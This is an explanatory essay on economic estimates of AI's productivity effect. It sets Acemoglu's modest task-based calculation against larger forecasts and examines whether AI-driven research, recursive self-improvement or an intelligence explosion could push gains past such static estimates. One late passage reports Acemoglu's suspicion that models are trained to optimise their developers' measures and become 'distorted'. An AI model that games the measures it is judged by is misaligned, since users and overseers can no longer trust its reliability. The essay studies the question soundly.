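# Can static economic models capture the effects of AI that improves itself?

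## How economists estimate AI's effect on productivity, and what self-improving AI would change

Economists who estimate how much artificial intelligence (AI) will add to productivity usually begin with a list of the tasks people do at work. They judge which tasks AI can do or speed up, estimate the saving on each, and add up the savings across the economy. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025) made the best-known calculation of this kind in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, and put the gain below one percent over ten years. Other published estimates are many times larger.

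Part of the disagreement is about AI's role in its own development. AI systems now help write the code and run the experiments used to develop the next AI systems. A calculation based on what AI can do in one year may therefore miss much of what it will do a few years later. Such calculations are static estimates because the economist fixes AI's capabilities, the list of tasks, the extent of adoption and the pace of research in advance.

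### Output, labour productivity and total factor productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a period, and it can grow because more people work. Labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, removes that effect, but it still rises when each worker gets more machinery. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to all inputs combined, so it rises only when the same labour and capital yield more.

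The US Bureau of Labor Statistics measures both kinds of productivity, and its guide *What’s the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* compares three firms that dig trenches. At the first, ten people with hand tools dig a mile a day. At the second, two people with an excavator also dig a mile, so labour productivity is five times as high. But the excavator costs as much as eight workers, and once the comparison includes that cost, the two firms have the same total factor productivity (TFP). The third firm also has two people and an excavator but digs a mile and a half, so its TFP is 50 percent higher, perhaps because of better scheduling or training.

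Statisticians find TFP by subtraction. They take the growth of output, deduct the growth of inputs, and call the remainder TFP growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives the figures for US private business outside farming in 2025: output grew 2.6 percent, combined inputs grew 1.7 percent, and TFP grew 0.8 percent after rounding. Labour productivity grew faster, by 2.2 percent. TFP supplied 0.8 points of that, extra capital per hour worked supplied 0.9, and changes in the make-up of the workforce supplied 0.4. (These figures leave out government, non-profit bodies and households, so they do not translate one for one into GDP.)

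Capital deepening is the contribution of extra capital per worker to labour productivity growth. The RAND economist Tobias Sytsma (2025) points out in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth* that building data centres can raise labour productivity almost mechanically, while growth in total factor productivity (TFP) usually takes longer to appear. Two forecasters can agree about AI and still publish very different numbers if one reports TFP and the other GDP.

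They can also misunderstand each other by confusing a one-time gain in the level of TFP with a lasting increase in its growth rate. US business TFP grew by an average of 0.9 percent a year between 1987 and 2025, which compounds to about 9 percent in a decade. Suppose AI raises the level of TFP by 1 percent over ten years. Yearly growth then averages about 1.0 percent instead of 0.9 during that decade. If nothing further happens, growth returns to 0.9 percent and TFP stays 1 percent above where it would otherwise have been. If AI instead adds a full percentage point to growth every year, the gap is about 10 percent after ten years and keeps widening.

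### From tasks to the whole economy

In a task-based model, output comes from many tasks, each done by workers or machines. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, build on Joseph Zeira's 1998 version, in which a unit of capital can replace a unit of labour once a task becomes automatable. They treat AI as the latest stage in a process of automation that runs from the spinning jenny through electricity to computer chips, so they can check their model against two centuries of growth.

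An invented insurance office shows the arithmetic. It costs $100,000 a month to run, of which $60,000 goes on wages and the rest on premises and equipment. Its staff do four tasks:

| Task | Monthly wages | Can AI help? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing letters | $18,000 | Yes |
| Checking forms | $12,000 | Yes |
| Talking to claimants by phone | $18,000 | No |
| Inspecting damaged property | $12,000 | No |

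Letters and forms are exposed tasks, meaning tasks that AI is judged able to do or speed up. They account for half of the wage bill, or $30,000 a month. Suppose the staff use AI on 40 percent of this work (the adoption share) and that it cuts the cost of each letter or form by 25 percent. The office saves 25 percent of 40 percent of $30,000, or $3,000 a month. It produces the same output at a 3 percent lower total cost.

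Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, apply the same multiplication to the US economy:

$$\text{TFP gain} \approx s_L \times m \times d \times a$$

Here $s_L$ is labour's share of total costs, $m$ the exposed share of the work people do, $d$ the adoption share, and $a$ the saving each time AI is used. For the office, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.03. For the middle scenario of their three for 2030, it gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, a gain of about 3 percent. They measure the saving in logarithms, so 0.45 corresponds to a fall in cost of about 36 percent. GDP in the same scenario is 8.3 percent higher than without AI, mostly because firms add machines and computing power to do the automated work.

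The step from one office to a country rests on Hulten's theorem, from Charles Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*. A small productivity gain in one activity raises aggregate productivity by that gain times the activity's share of spending. In symbols, adapted from Mukoyama (2021), in *Hulten’s Theorem*:

$$\frac{\Delta TFP}{TFP} \approx \sum_i \delta_i \, \frac{\Delta z_i}{z_i}, \qquad \delta_i = \frac{\text{sales of activity } i}{\text{GDP}}$$

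The term $z_i$ is the productivity of activity $i$, and economists call $\delta_i$ its Domar weight. The weights can add up to more than one because firms sell to other firms as well as to households. If steelmakers' sales equal 2 percent of GDP, a 1 percent gain in their productivity raises aggregate productivity by 0.02 percent, even though households buy almost no steel.

For small improvements in an efficient economy, economists can estimate the gain in output without knowing much about how workers and customers respond when something gets cheaper. Under perfect competition, firms have already placed workers and machines where they are worth most, so the last dollar spent on an input yields about the same value in every use. When one activity improves slightly, some workers move elsewhere, but they move between jobs of nearly equal value, so the moves add almost nothing to output. The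 gain is therefore roughly the direct saving, which is the money spent on the activity times the percentage saved. Where monopolies or taxes keep workers from the jobs where they are worth most, moving them does change total output, and spending shares alone give the wrong answer.

The theorem is also less accurate for large changes, because they alter the spending shares. *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, a research summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, uses energy as an example. Energy sales are normally around 2 percent of GDP, so a small disruption does little harm. A severe cut in oil supply raises oil's share of spending, so a calculation based on the old 2 percent understates the damage.

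How far the shares move depends on how easily one task can replace another. The elasticity of substitution between two tasks is the percentage by which buyers shift their purchases towards one of them when its relative price falls by one percent. If it is below one, the tasks are complements. Purchases of the cheaper task then rise by less than its price falls, so it takes a smaller share of spending. The insurance office would not want many more letters if they became cheaper, because every claim still needs a phone call and perhaps an inspection. The inspection is a weak link, a necessary task that improves slowly and so limits total output. Aghion and colleagues expect growth to depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

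Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity at 0.5, although published estimates fall on both sides of one, so their exact solution for the middle scenario is slightly lower than the first-order estimate (0.029 versus 0.032). The first-order approximation works well enough for a gain of this size but much less well for an extreme one. If AI did the same 12 percent of human work for free, total costs would fall by only about 14 percent under their cost formula, with wages and capital costs unchanged, whereas the approximation would put no limit on the gain.

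### How research produces new ideas

Cheaper letters and forms raise the level of output. For growth that continues year after year, economists look to new ideas, and the usual starting point is an equation that Charles Jones developed in the 1990s:

$$\dot{A} = \nu R^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

Here $A$ is the existing stock of ideas, $\dot{A}$ the flow of new ones, $R$ the effort that goes into research, and $\nu$ a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most one. If it is below one, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the number of discoveries, for instance because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\phi$ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. Old ideas can make new ones easier to find, as a better microscope does, or harder, because people find the easy ones first.

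Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate of ideas, $\nu R^{\lambda} A^{\phi - 1}$. If $\phi$ is below one and research effort stays the same, this rate falls as the stock of ideas grows, which economists call diminishing returns to research. For example, if $\phi = 0$, a fixed team finds the same number of ideas every year, so the growth rate has halved by the time the stock has doubled. Steady growth therefore needs ever more research effort, a pattern economists have found in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

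A one-off increase in research effort, even a permanent one, therefore speeds up growth only for a time. Growth then returns to its old rate, leaving productivity at a higher level than it would otherwise have reached. With the values Korinek and colleagues use, 1 percent more research effort eventually raises the stock of ideas by about 0.35 percent, over decades. For AI to raise the growth rate for longer than that, research effort has to keep rising, and AI progress could keep it rising.

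*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) fits the equation to AI research. Here $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given standard. Between 2019 and 2026, the computing power needed to match GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, fell by a factor of about 700. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms, so progress feeds back into research even if the number of human researchers stays constant. Whether this loop can overcome diminishing returns depends on the size of a few elasticities.

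### What recursive self-improvement means

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" in several senses. The broad sense, AI systems contributing to the research that produces more capable AI systems, suits the economic question best because even partial help raises research effort. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". The company also reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, while people were still better at choosing what to work on. Recursive self-improvement had therefore clearly begun by then in the broad sense, but not in Anthropic's.

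Fully automating research is a further step, separate from speeding it up. Cunningham and colleagues call AI research automatable when AI, unaided and at equal cost, can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers. Even then, a company might keep employing people because of regulation or slow adoption. Progress could still slow in a laboratory with no people if each improvement made the next one much harder to find.

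Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers or computing power. It does not require full automation. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as the more extreme case in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. In the idea equation, whether this happens depends on $\phi$, adjusted to include AI's own contribution to research. If outside inputs are fixed and $\phi$ stays above one permanently, the stock of ideas reaches infinity at a finite date. If $\phi$ is below one, growth fades even when machines do all the work. The mathematician I. J. Good left out this condition when he wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". The exponent can also fall over time as data, computing power or human judgement runs short,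 in which case progress spurts and then slows.

### What a static estimate holds fixed

The insurance office's 3 percent figure depends on four things staying the same after the calculation: what AI can do, the list of tasks and their weights, the adoption share, and the pace of research. Self-improving AI might change all of them.

Suppose a later model can also handle phone calls, so that exposed work rises from 50 to 80 percent of wages. Suppose too that the staff use AI on 80 percent of that work instead of 40, and that each use saves 50 percent instead of 25. The monthly saving then rises from $3,000 to $19,200, even though no input has more than doubled, because the formula multiplies the inputs. So far the office still works the same way, but it could also start settling simple claims on the spot, without a letter or form. Economists call this task restructuring. A calculation based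 on the old task list leaves out this saving, because it comes from eliminating tasks on the list. Faster research could also bring better products and methods to firms that never use AI themselves.

None of this requires economists to give up task-based theory. Korinek and colleagues use a task-based model in which exposure, adoption and the saving per use all rise along set paths to 2030. Spending weights shift as costs change, new tasks for workers can appear, and the stock of ideas responds to AI. Since one task-based framework can vary all four of the things that static estimates hold fixed, an objection to a particular static estimate may apply to its inputs rather than to the theory.

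In their model, however, AI's abilities improve on a schedule that the economists choose, and an improvement in AI does not bring the next one forward. They acknowledge that they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation, and that their figures for AI's effect on innovation are therefore probably a lower bound. To capture AI improving itself, the model would have to make the exposed share and the saving per use depend on how capable AI had already become.

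## The case for the modest estimate

Acemoglu's estimate includes no such feedback. He multiplied three numbers from studies that other researchers released in 2023 and 2024 by a fourth from the US national accounts. The product, 0.66 percent, is the rise in TFP he expects from AI over ten years, and he calls it "non-trivial but modest". He was answering much larger forecasts from the bank Goldman Sachs and the consultancy McKinsey. In *AI and Growth* (June 2024), Aghion and Bunel put different numbers into the same formula and got a gain ten times as large.

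### The calculation

$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.535 \approx 0.0066$$

Tasks that make up 20 percent of GDP are exposed to AI, and firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those within ten years, so AI affects 4.6 percent of the economy. It cuts labour costs in those tasks by 27 percent. Labour is only 53.5 percent of their cost, so their total cost falls by 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over the decade, or about 0.06 percentage points a year. An addition that small would be very hard to detect in the statistics next to the usual growth of 0.9 percent a year.

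The estimated gain stays fairly small even if one input changes dramatically. If AI did all the labour in the affected 4.6 percent of the economy at no cost, the gain would be about 2.5 percent. If firms used AI on every exposed task and saved as much on each as Acemoglu assumes, the gain would be 2.9 percent.

### Where the inputs come from

The exposure figure comes from Eloundou and colleagues, researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania, who released their study in March 2023 and published it in a journal the next year. They took 19,265 tasks from a US government database of occupations and had OpenAI's GPT-4 judge how far a language model could do or speed up each one. GPT-4 had been released days earlier. It could draft a letter, summarise a document or write a short program on request, but it could not carry out a project unsupervised. The researchers allowed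 for some progress by also counting tasks that a language model might manage with extra software built around it. Acemoglu used this wider measure. He counted a task as exposed only if AI would affect more than half of its activities, then weighted occupations by their total wages to reach 20 percent.

That cut-off leaves out a lot of partial help, which lowers the estimate, but it also treats a task with three quarters of its activities affected as wholly exposed, which raises it.

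Not every task exposed to AI is worth automating. To estimate the share that is, Acemoglu used a study by Svanberg and colleagues (2024), which compared the cost of computer vision systems (software that interprets images) with the wages they would save. It found that automation would pay in 23 percent of the relevant work. Acemoglu had no comparable study of language models, so he applied this figure to every kind of AI, which he admits "is not an innocuous step". The figure may be too low for office work, because a company can rent a general language model and try it on dozens of tasks the same afternoon, whereas one that wants a camera to spot faulty parts usually has to collect images and train a system for its own production line.

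Acemoglu describes the 23 percent as the share that firms can profitably automate within ten years. Aghion and Bunel point out that Svanberg and colleagues calculated it at current costs, so using it for a whole decade assumes that AI doesn't get cheaper. Acemoglu tests this assumption and says that if the cost of vision systems fell by 10 percent a year, the profitable share might reach 30 percent and the TFP gain about 0.9 percent. He considers even that rate of decline aggressive, because cheaper chips don't reduce the cost of the programmers and data that a system also needs.

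The 27 percent saving is the average of two results from 2023. Noy and Zhang gave professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases, designed to take 20 to 30 minutes. Those with access to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, finished 40 percent faster, and graders scored their work 18 percent higher. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a company that gave its customer service staff an AI assistant that suggested replies. The staff resolved problems about 14 percent faster on average, though the most skilled fifth did not improve. Acemoglu counted only the gains in speed because the studies disagreed about quality.

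He also left a third experiment out of his main estimate. Peng and colleagues asked freelance programmers to build a simple web server, and those using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on a descendant of GPT-3, finished 55.8 percent faster. Acemoglu thought the task was too well defined, and Copilot too well trained for it, for the result to generalise far. Including it raises the labour saving to 36 percent and the ten-year gain to 0.89 percent. His reason for excluding it was fair in 2024, but programming has since become one of the jobs that AI has changed most, which makes leaving it out of a ten-year estimate harder to justify.

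In all three experiments, a person stayed in charge and used AI to speed up one piece of work. None tested an agent, an AI system that carries out a long series of steps by itself. The formula therefore uses the saving from assistants of 2023 or earlier.

Two versions of the estimate are in circulation because Acemoglu changed how he calculated the labour share, though his view of AI stayed the same. In the April 2024 draft, he used a labour share of 57 percent and put the gain at 0.71 percent. In the later version, he weighted each industry's labour share by its exposure to AI. Exposed tasks are slightly more common in industries that spend less of their income on wages, so the share fell to 53.5 percent and the estimate to 0.66 percent.

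### Hard-to-learn tasks and the step to GDP

Acemoglu thinks that even 0.66 percent is probably too high, because the experiments tested AI on work that is easy to learn. After a password reset, it is clear whether the customer can log in, and thousands of past conversations show which replies solved the problem. Other work is harder to learn because the right decision depends on details of the situation, and there is often no objective measure of whether someone did it well. A manager who turns down a supplier may never find out whether the choice was right. Acemoglu argues that AI will save less in such tasks because it has no clear record of success to imitate.

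Allowing for tasks that are hard to learn lowers the estimate from 0.66 to 0.53 percent, or by about a fifth. The reduction would be roughly that large if, say, a quarter of the affected work were hard to learn and AI saved only a quarter as much on it. The size of the reduction is a judgement, since the experiments did not measure savings on hard tasks. The distinction between easy and hard tasks has held up well, with AI improving fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in code and mathematics. If AI turned out to learn hard tasks just as well, the estimate would only return to 0.66 percent.

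GDP rises by more than TFP because firms respond to cheaper production by adding machines and buildings. In the standard growth model the capital stock eventually grows in proportion to output. If $g_A$ is the TFP gain, $g_Y$ the GDP gain and $s_L$ the labour share, then

$$g_Y = g_A + (1 - s_L)\,g_Y \quad\Rightarrow\quad g_Y = \frac{g_A}{s_L}$$

With a TFP gain of 0.66 percent and an economy-wide labour share of about 57.6 percent, GDP rises by about 1.15 percent. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives Acemoglu's range as 1.1 to 1.6 percent over ten years. The upper figures assume that firms invest more in response to AI. Part of the additional GDP pays for that investment, so consumers do not gain all of it.

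### What the number leaves out

In Acemoglu's model, AI can raise productivity in four ways, not all of which the formula counts. It can take over tasks from workers, or it can help workers with tasks they keep, for instance by writing drafts for them to correct. It can also improve work that machines already do, such as detecting intruders on a computer network. Finally, it can create new tasks.

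Acemoglu's ten-year estimate includes only the gains from automating tasks and from helping workers. He does not separate the two because the experiments he uses did not. A programmer who accepts Copilot's suggestions, for example, has handed over some subtasks and has more time for the rest. Acemoglu leaves out improvements to existing automation because, he argues, language models affect different work from the robots and business software of earlier decades.

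Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, an interview for *Fortune*, reports Acemoglu's view that the large gains would come from AI that lets workers do new tasks, which they could not do before. But nobody can measure the GDP share of a task that does not exist yet. Some new tasks may also do harm, such as Acemoglu's example of designing algorithms for online manipulation, which brings in revenue and so adds to GDP while leaving people worse off. New tasks could therefore raise measured output by more than they raise welfare.

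Acemoglu also leaves out AI's effect on science. He knew of the advances in predicting protein shapes and finding new crystals, but did not expect such discoveries to change the economy on a large scale within ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a paper about AI's macroeconomic effects cannot set aside the most important channels in a sentence. This is a good objection to the paper's title and to anyone who quotes 0.66 percent as the whole effect of AI, but it weakens the estimate for the channels he did count much less. A lack of data is a reason to leave new tasks out of a calculation, but it does not show that they will contribute nothing. His omission of science rests on a prediction about timing, which could be wrong.

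### The same formula with larger inputs

Aghion and Bunel accept the formula but dispute its inputs. For exposure they use Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023), who looked at the abilities each job requires instead of its list of tasks and put the exposed share at about 60 percent in the United States. For profitability they return to Svanberg and colleagues, who also estimated the effect of cheaper computing. If its price kept falling by about 22 percent a year, as it had been, using AI would be profitable for about half of the exposed tasks after ten years.

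Their labour saving of 40 percent comes from the same three experiments. They include the programmers, and they take a later reading from the customer service company, where the gain was 14 percent in the first month but settled at about 25 percent once staff had used the assistant for a while. The average of 55.8, 40 and 25 is 40. For the labour share they keep the 57 percent of Acemoglu's April draft. The result is

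$$0.60 \times 0.50 \times 0.40 \times 0.57 \approx 0.068$$

or 6.8 percent over ten years, about 0.68 percentage points a year.

*Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator from the MIT Stone Center, which Acemoglu co-directs, shows the two groups of inputs side by side. It also includes the inputs of Korinek and colleagues, who forecast to 2030. The last column below shows how Acemoglu's 0.66 percent changes as his inputs are replaced one after another.

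| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Ten-year gain after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share of exposed tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 4.3% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 6.4% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 6.8% |

Because the inputs multiply, logarithms are the fairest way to divide up the gap. Exposure accounts for 47 percent of it, profitability for 33 percent, the saving for 17 percent and the labour share for 3 percent. The labour share is hardly a disagreement, since Aghion and Bunel used a number that Acemoglu later revised.

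Aghion and Bunel have the better case on profitability. Acemoglu is right that chips are only part of the cost of using AI, but a ten-year forecast in which the overall cost does not fall is hard to defend. Changing that input alone raises his estimate to 1.4 percent. Using their figure for the saving as well raises it to 2.1 percent.

The 60 percent is much shakier. A job can draw heavily on abilities that AI has without AI being able to do most of its tasks. The savings in the formula also come from writing, programming and answering customers, which suit language models unusually well. To get 6.8 percent, one has to assume that AI saves as much on average across a far wider range of work. One could also defend 60 percent by arguing that AI will be able to do that much by the mid-2030s, even though it could not in 2023. That may well be true, but then the input is a forecast of AI progress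 and needs its own evidence.

Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that their estimate is uncertain. The lowest and highest values they found in the literature give a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. They also estimated the effect by assuming that AI would do as much as earlier technologies. Productivity growth rose by 1.3 points when electricity spread through European industry in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer boom that began in the late 1990s. These figures are for labour productivity, so they are not quite comparable with the estimate of 0.68 points for TFP. This method also assumes that AI belongs in the same class as electricity, which is much of what is in dispute.

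Like Acemoglu, they leave out AI's contribution to new ideas, so they say their estimate may be a lower bound. They add that a few large companies control the data and computing power AI needs and could hold back the gains by keeping new firms out. Aghion has since become more optimistic. According to 第一财经's *诺奖得主阿吉翁：AI有望使生产率增速每年提高1.08个百分点* (2026), a Chinese business news report, he told a conference in September 2026 that AI could add about 1.08 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, possibly more than the computer revolution did.

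Other economists now use both forecasts as reference points. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) compare predictions for labour productivity. They put Acemoglu's at the low end, at 0.1 points a year, and both their own earlier estimate and Aghion and Bunel's at about 1 point.

### What the formula is good for

The main argument for Acemoglu's method is that it requires forecasters to specify where the gains will come from. A forecast that only compares AI with electricity can leave this out. Suppose someone expects AI to raise TFP by 10 percent in ten years. If each use of AI cuts total costs by 14.4 percent, as Acemoglu assumes, firms must be using it on tasks worth about 69 percent of GDP. With Aghion and Bunel's larger saving, the figure is 44 percent. Readers can then ask which tasks those are, and whether hospitals, builders and schools will have changed that much of their work by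 then.

The formula also limits how large the gain can be. If the exposed share stays at 20 percent, but firms use AI on all of it and the labour becomes free, the gain is 0.20 × 0.535, or about 11 percent over ten years. Anyone who expects more from these channels has to claim that AI will be able to do tasks that were not on the list in 2023. People who believe in rapid AI progress will gladly claim this, but they should do so openly and name the tasks.

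Because the inputs are visible, other people can change them. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework with its own estimates of exposure to AI and cost savings, and the MIT calculator lets any visitor enter their own estimates.

A further defence is that the estimate covers only technology that already existed. Acemoglu compares an economy that has the AI and computer vision of the time with one that does not. On that reading, a better model released in 2026 does not refute him. He also warned repeatedly that his inputs were uncertain, and including some of the factors he left out would lower the estimate. For example, firms have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology, and he cites research in which the gains from digital technology take 20 years or more to appear.

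This defence is sound, but it limits how the estimate can be used. If the number describes only the AI of 2023 and 2024, it cannot also serve as a forecast of what AI will do by 2034, because firms will not be using GPT-4 then. The paper is mostly careful about this distinction, but public discussion of it has been less careful, including some of what Acemoglu has said since.

### Acemoglu on newer models

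Acemoglu has kept to his estimate. He explained it again in a 2025 *MIT Sloan Management Review* video, *Nobel Laureate Busts the AI Hype*. In May 2026 he told *MIT Technology Review* that his view had not changed much in two years, according to Digital Today, a Korean news site, although he named AI agents as something to watch. A month later Lichtenberg reported his forecast as roughly 0.55 percent over the next decade, with about 5 percent of tasks profitably automated and GDP up by 1 to 1.5 percent. The 0.55 is the same figure that the April 2024 draft gave for hard-to-learn tasks, although agents had since arrived and the ten-year window had moved forward two years.

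Acemoglu has reasons for not changing his estimate. He told Lichtenberg that automation brings large productivity gains only when machines do a task much more cheaply or much better than people. A firm can automate widely and gain little if the improvement is slight or if the cost of fitting AI into the business offsets it. In a July 2026 essay, published in Chinese by 虎嗅网 as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), he grants that AI's achievements in programming and radiology are remarkable. But he says they were made in laboratory conditions, where the setting is clear, and that AI is still far from reliable and general enough to automate whole jobs. He expects it to be able to replace less than 5 percent of work in the next ten years.

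His historical example in the essay is speech recognition. By 1997, Dragon NaturallySpeaking could take dictation with 95 percent accuracy, but consumers got little benefit from the technology for the next two decades because of corporate takeovers, products aimed at the wrong market and compatibility problems. The example shows that a technology can work long before people gain much from it. But it is only one case, and ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users within about two years.

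For software, the remark about laboratory conditions no longer holds. By May 2026, Claude was writing most of the code that Anthropic merged, and that code went into products people pay for. The remark is easier to defend for the economy as a whole. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effect on aggregate productivity was small so far. That agrees with Acemoglu, but Aghion and Bunel also expected a delay while firms reorganised, so we can't tell from a slow start which of them is right.

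By the autumn of 2026, Acemoglu was arguing that AI companies may be creating "distorted intelligence rather than superintelligence", though he had "no doubt that current AI models have impressive capabilities". He made the argument in an exchange with the economist Joshua Gans, collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026). He suspects that training optimizes models for the measures their developers set, and that the models will fail more often as people demand more of them. Gans replied that a system can be both superintelligent and distorted. The distortion matters for productivity if it makes AI too unreliable to use without constant checking. In that case, the saving per task will stay low however capable the models become, and an estimate based on the assistants of 2023 may hold for longer than its inputs would justify. If the models become reliable as well as capable,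 all three inputs that Acemoglu took from those early studies will be too low.

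## The case that self-improving AI escapes the modest estimate

People who expect much faster growth think those inputs will rise, and that AI itself will help to raise them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) quote an informal version of the argument in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* On this view, robotics may take longer than software, and regulation may slow AI's spread in medicine and law. But once AI can automate AI research, "that's enough", because millions of automated researchers would soon remove any remaining obstacles. This argument combines several claims, and some forecasts need all of them while others need only one or two.

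### Six premises

1. AI will come to do tasks that today's exposure lists leave out.
2. AI will speed up AI research, so this happens sooner than human researchers alone could manage.
3. The gains will spread from AI research to ordinary work, and to research in other fields.
4. Firms will restructure work around AI instead of only speeding up their existing steps.
5. Firms will adopt AI widely within the forecast period.
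6. The tasks that still need people will not cap output.

The gain could exceed Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66 percent even without self-improving AI. Raising either the exposed share or the adoption share in his formula by half gives 1.0 percent, and raising both by half gives 1.5 percent. A few years of ordinary progress would be enough for both increases.

Wider exposure and adoption can raise the gain only up to a limit, though. If firms used AI on every task in the economy and saved 27 percent of the labour cost on each, as in the experiments of 2023, the gain would be 0.27 × 0.535, or about 14 percent over the decade. A larger gain would require faster innovation or a larger saving per task, which better AI or restructured work might bring.

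The most extreme forecasts are of explosive growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In the first, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite on any given date. In the second, output becomes infinite on a particular date, which economists call a singularity. No real economy can have infinite output, so a singularity in a model is best read as growth so fast that the model no longer applies.

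| Conclusion | Premises it needs |
|---|---|
| TFP gain above 0.66% in ten years | 1 or 5 |
| TFP gain above about 14% in ten years | 1 and 5, with either a larger saving per task (4 would help) or faster innovation (2 and 3) |
| Growth that stays faster for good | 1, 3 and 5, with AI taking over more research tasks every year |
| Explosive growth driven by AI research | 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 |

The last row omits restructuring because the models of explosive growth don't use it. A firm that replaces workers with AI one for one, and changes nothing else, still earns money that can pay for more AI.

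The informal argument needs five premises to be true, and they aren't independent. AI that could do a good engineer's job would probably also help to design robots and to write the software that lets firms adopt AI, so premise 2 makes premises 1, 3 and 5 more likely. The argument relies heavily on this connection. If the premises were independent and each had a 70 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 17 percent. The connection helps least with premise 6, because people may keep some tasks for reasons of law or taste, which engineering can't change.

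### An early critique

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* is mainly a complaint about two channels that appear in Acemoglu's model but not in his estimate. One is better performance in work that machines already do, which Acemoglu left out because he thought language models affected different tasks. The essay's author replies that chatbots are only one use of the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Engineers also use transformers to train robots, steer cars and detect card fraud. The author adds that much of the growth of the second industrial revolution came from this channel, as electricity, machine tools and cheap steel improved processes that machines were already carrying out. (Factories also had to reorganise around electric motors, so better machines do not deserve all the credit.)

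The omitted channel could be large compared with the estimate. Machines, buildings and other capital receive about 42 percent of US income. If AI cut the cost of a tenth of what capital does by 15 percent, Hulten's theorem would give a gain of 0.6 percent, nearly as much as Acemoglu's total. The tenth and the 15 percent are invented, and AI will do little for buildings, which are a large part of capital. Still, this channel could double the estimate, so zero is a poor assumption.

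The other channel is new tasks. Acemoglu wrote that they can raise productivity by more than savings on existing tasks do, and he had modelled them in earlier work. Yet he quantified only harmful new tasks, such as manipulative advertising. Using studies of social media, he calculated that they might add 2 percent to GDP while lowering welfare by 0.72 percent. The essay's author objects that he gave no reason to expect more bad new tasks than good ones. The objection is fair, because data are lacking on future tasks of both kinds.

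The essay also gives a simple argument for premise 1. In 2018, few people would have listed graphic design or creative writing among the jobs most exposed to AI, but within a few years both were near the top. A list drawn up in 2023 is likely to become outdated in the same way.

The other large omission was science, which a reply to Acemoglu on the economics blog Marginal Revolution discussed in April 2024. According to the reply, a ten-year estimate is misleading if many of the gains arrive between years ten and fifteen, even when everything in the estimate is defensible. A reader of *Contra Acemoglu on AI* commented more generally that any model has to narrow the concept it is named after, which does no harm as long as economists say what they have left out.

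The essay's author is confident that Acemoglu's number will prove too low but doesn't offer another or say how quickly AI might speed up research. Estimating that speedup requires including AI in the equation for new ideas. According to *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026), the two leading economic views of AI and science differ on whether AI belongs in that equation.

### When machines do research

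In a 2017 model, Aghion, Jones and Jones divide research into many tasks, just as other models divide production. Machines do some of the tasks, people do the rest, and the tasks are complements.

Suppose machines take over a batch of research tasks and then no more. Researchers can now spend all their time on the remaining tasks, so discoveries come faster. But machines keep increasing in number while researchers do not, so the number of researchers soon limits the pace of discovery again. If $\phi$ is below one, the boost to growth therefore fades, as it does after any one-off increase in research effort.

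If machines instead take over a fixed fraction $\theta$ of the remaining tasks every year, the growth rate stays higher. The same researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which has the same effect as hiring more of them. With $\lambda$ set to one, ideas grow at the rate

$$g_A = \frac{g_C + g_S}{1-\phi}$$

where $g_S$ is growth in the number of researchers and $g_C$ is the growth in effective research that automation adds. When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, $g_C$ is twice $\theta$. Suppose the number of researchers never changes and $\phi$ is 0.5. If machines took over just half a percent of the remaining research tasks each year, ideas would grow by 2 percent a year indefinitely. This example is generous, because the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find points to a lower $\phi$. If $\phi$ is negative, machines can become the scarce input, and the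 equation no longer holds.

Growth can explode once machines do every research task:

$$\dot{A} = K A^{\phi}$$

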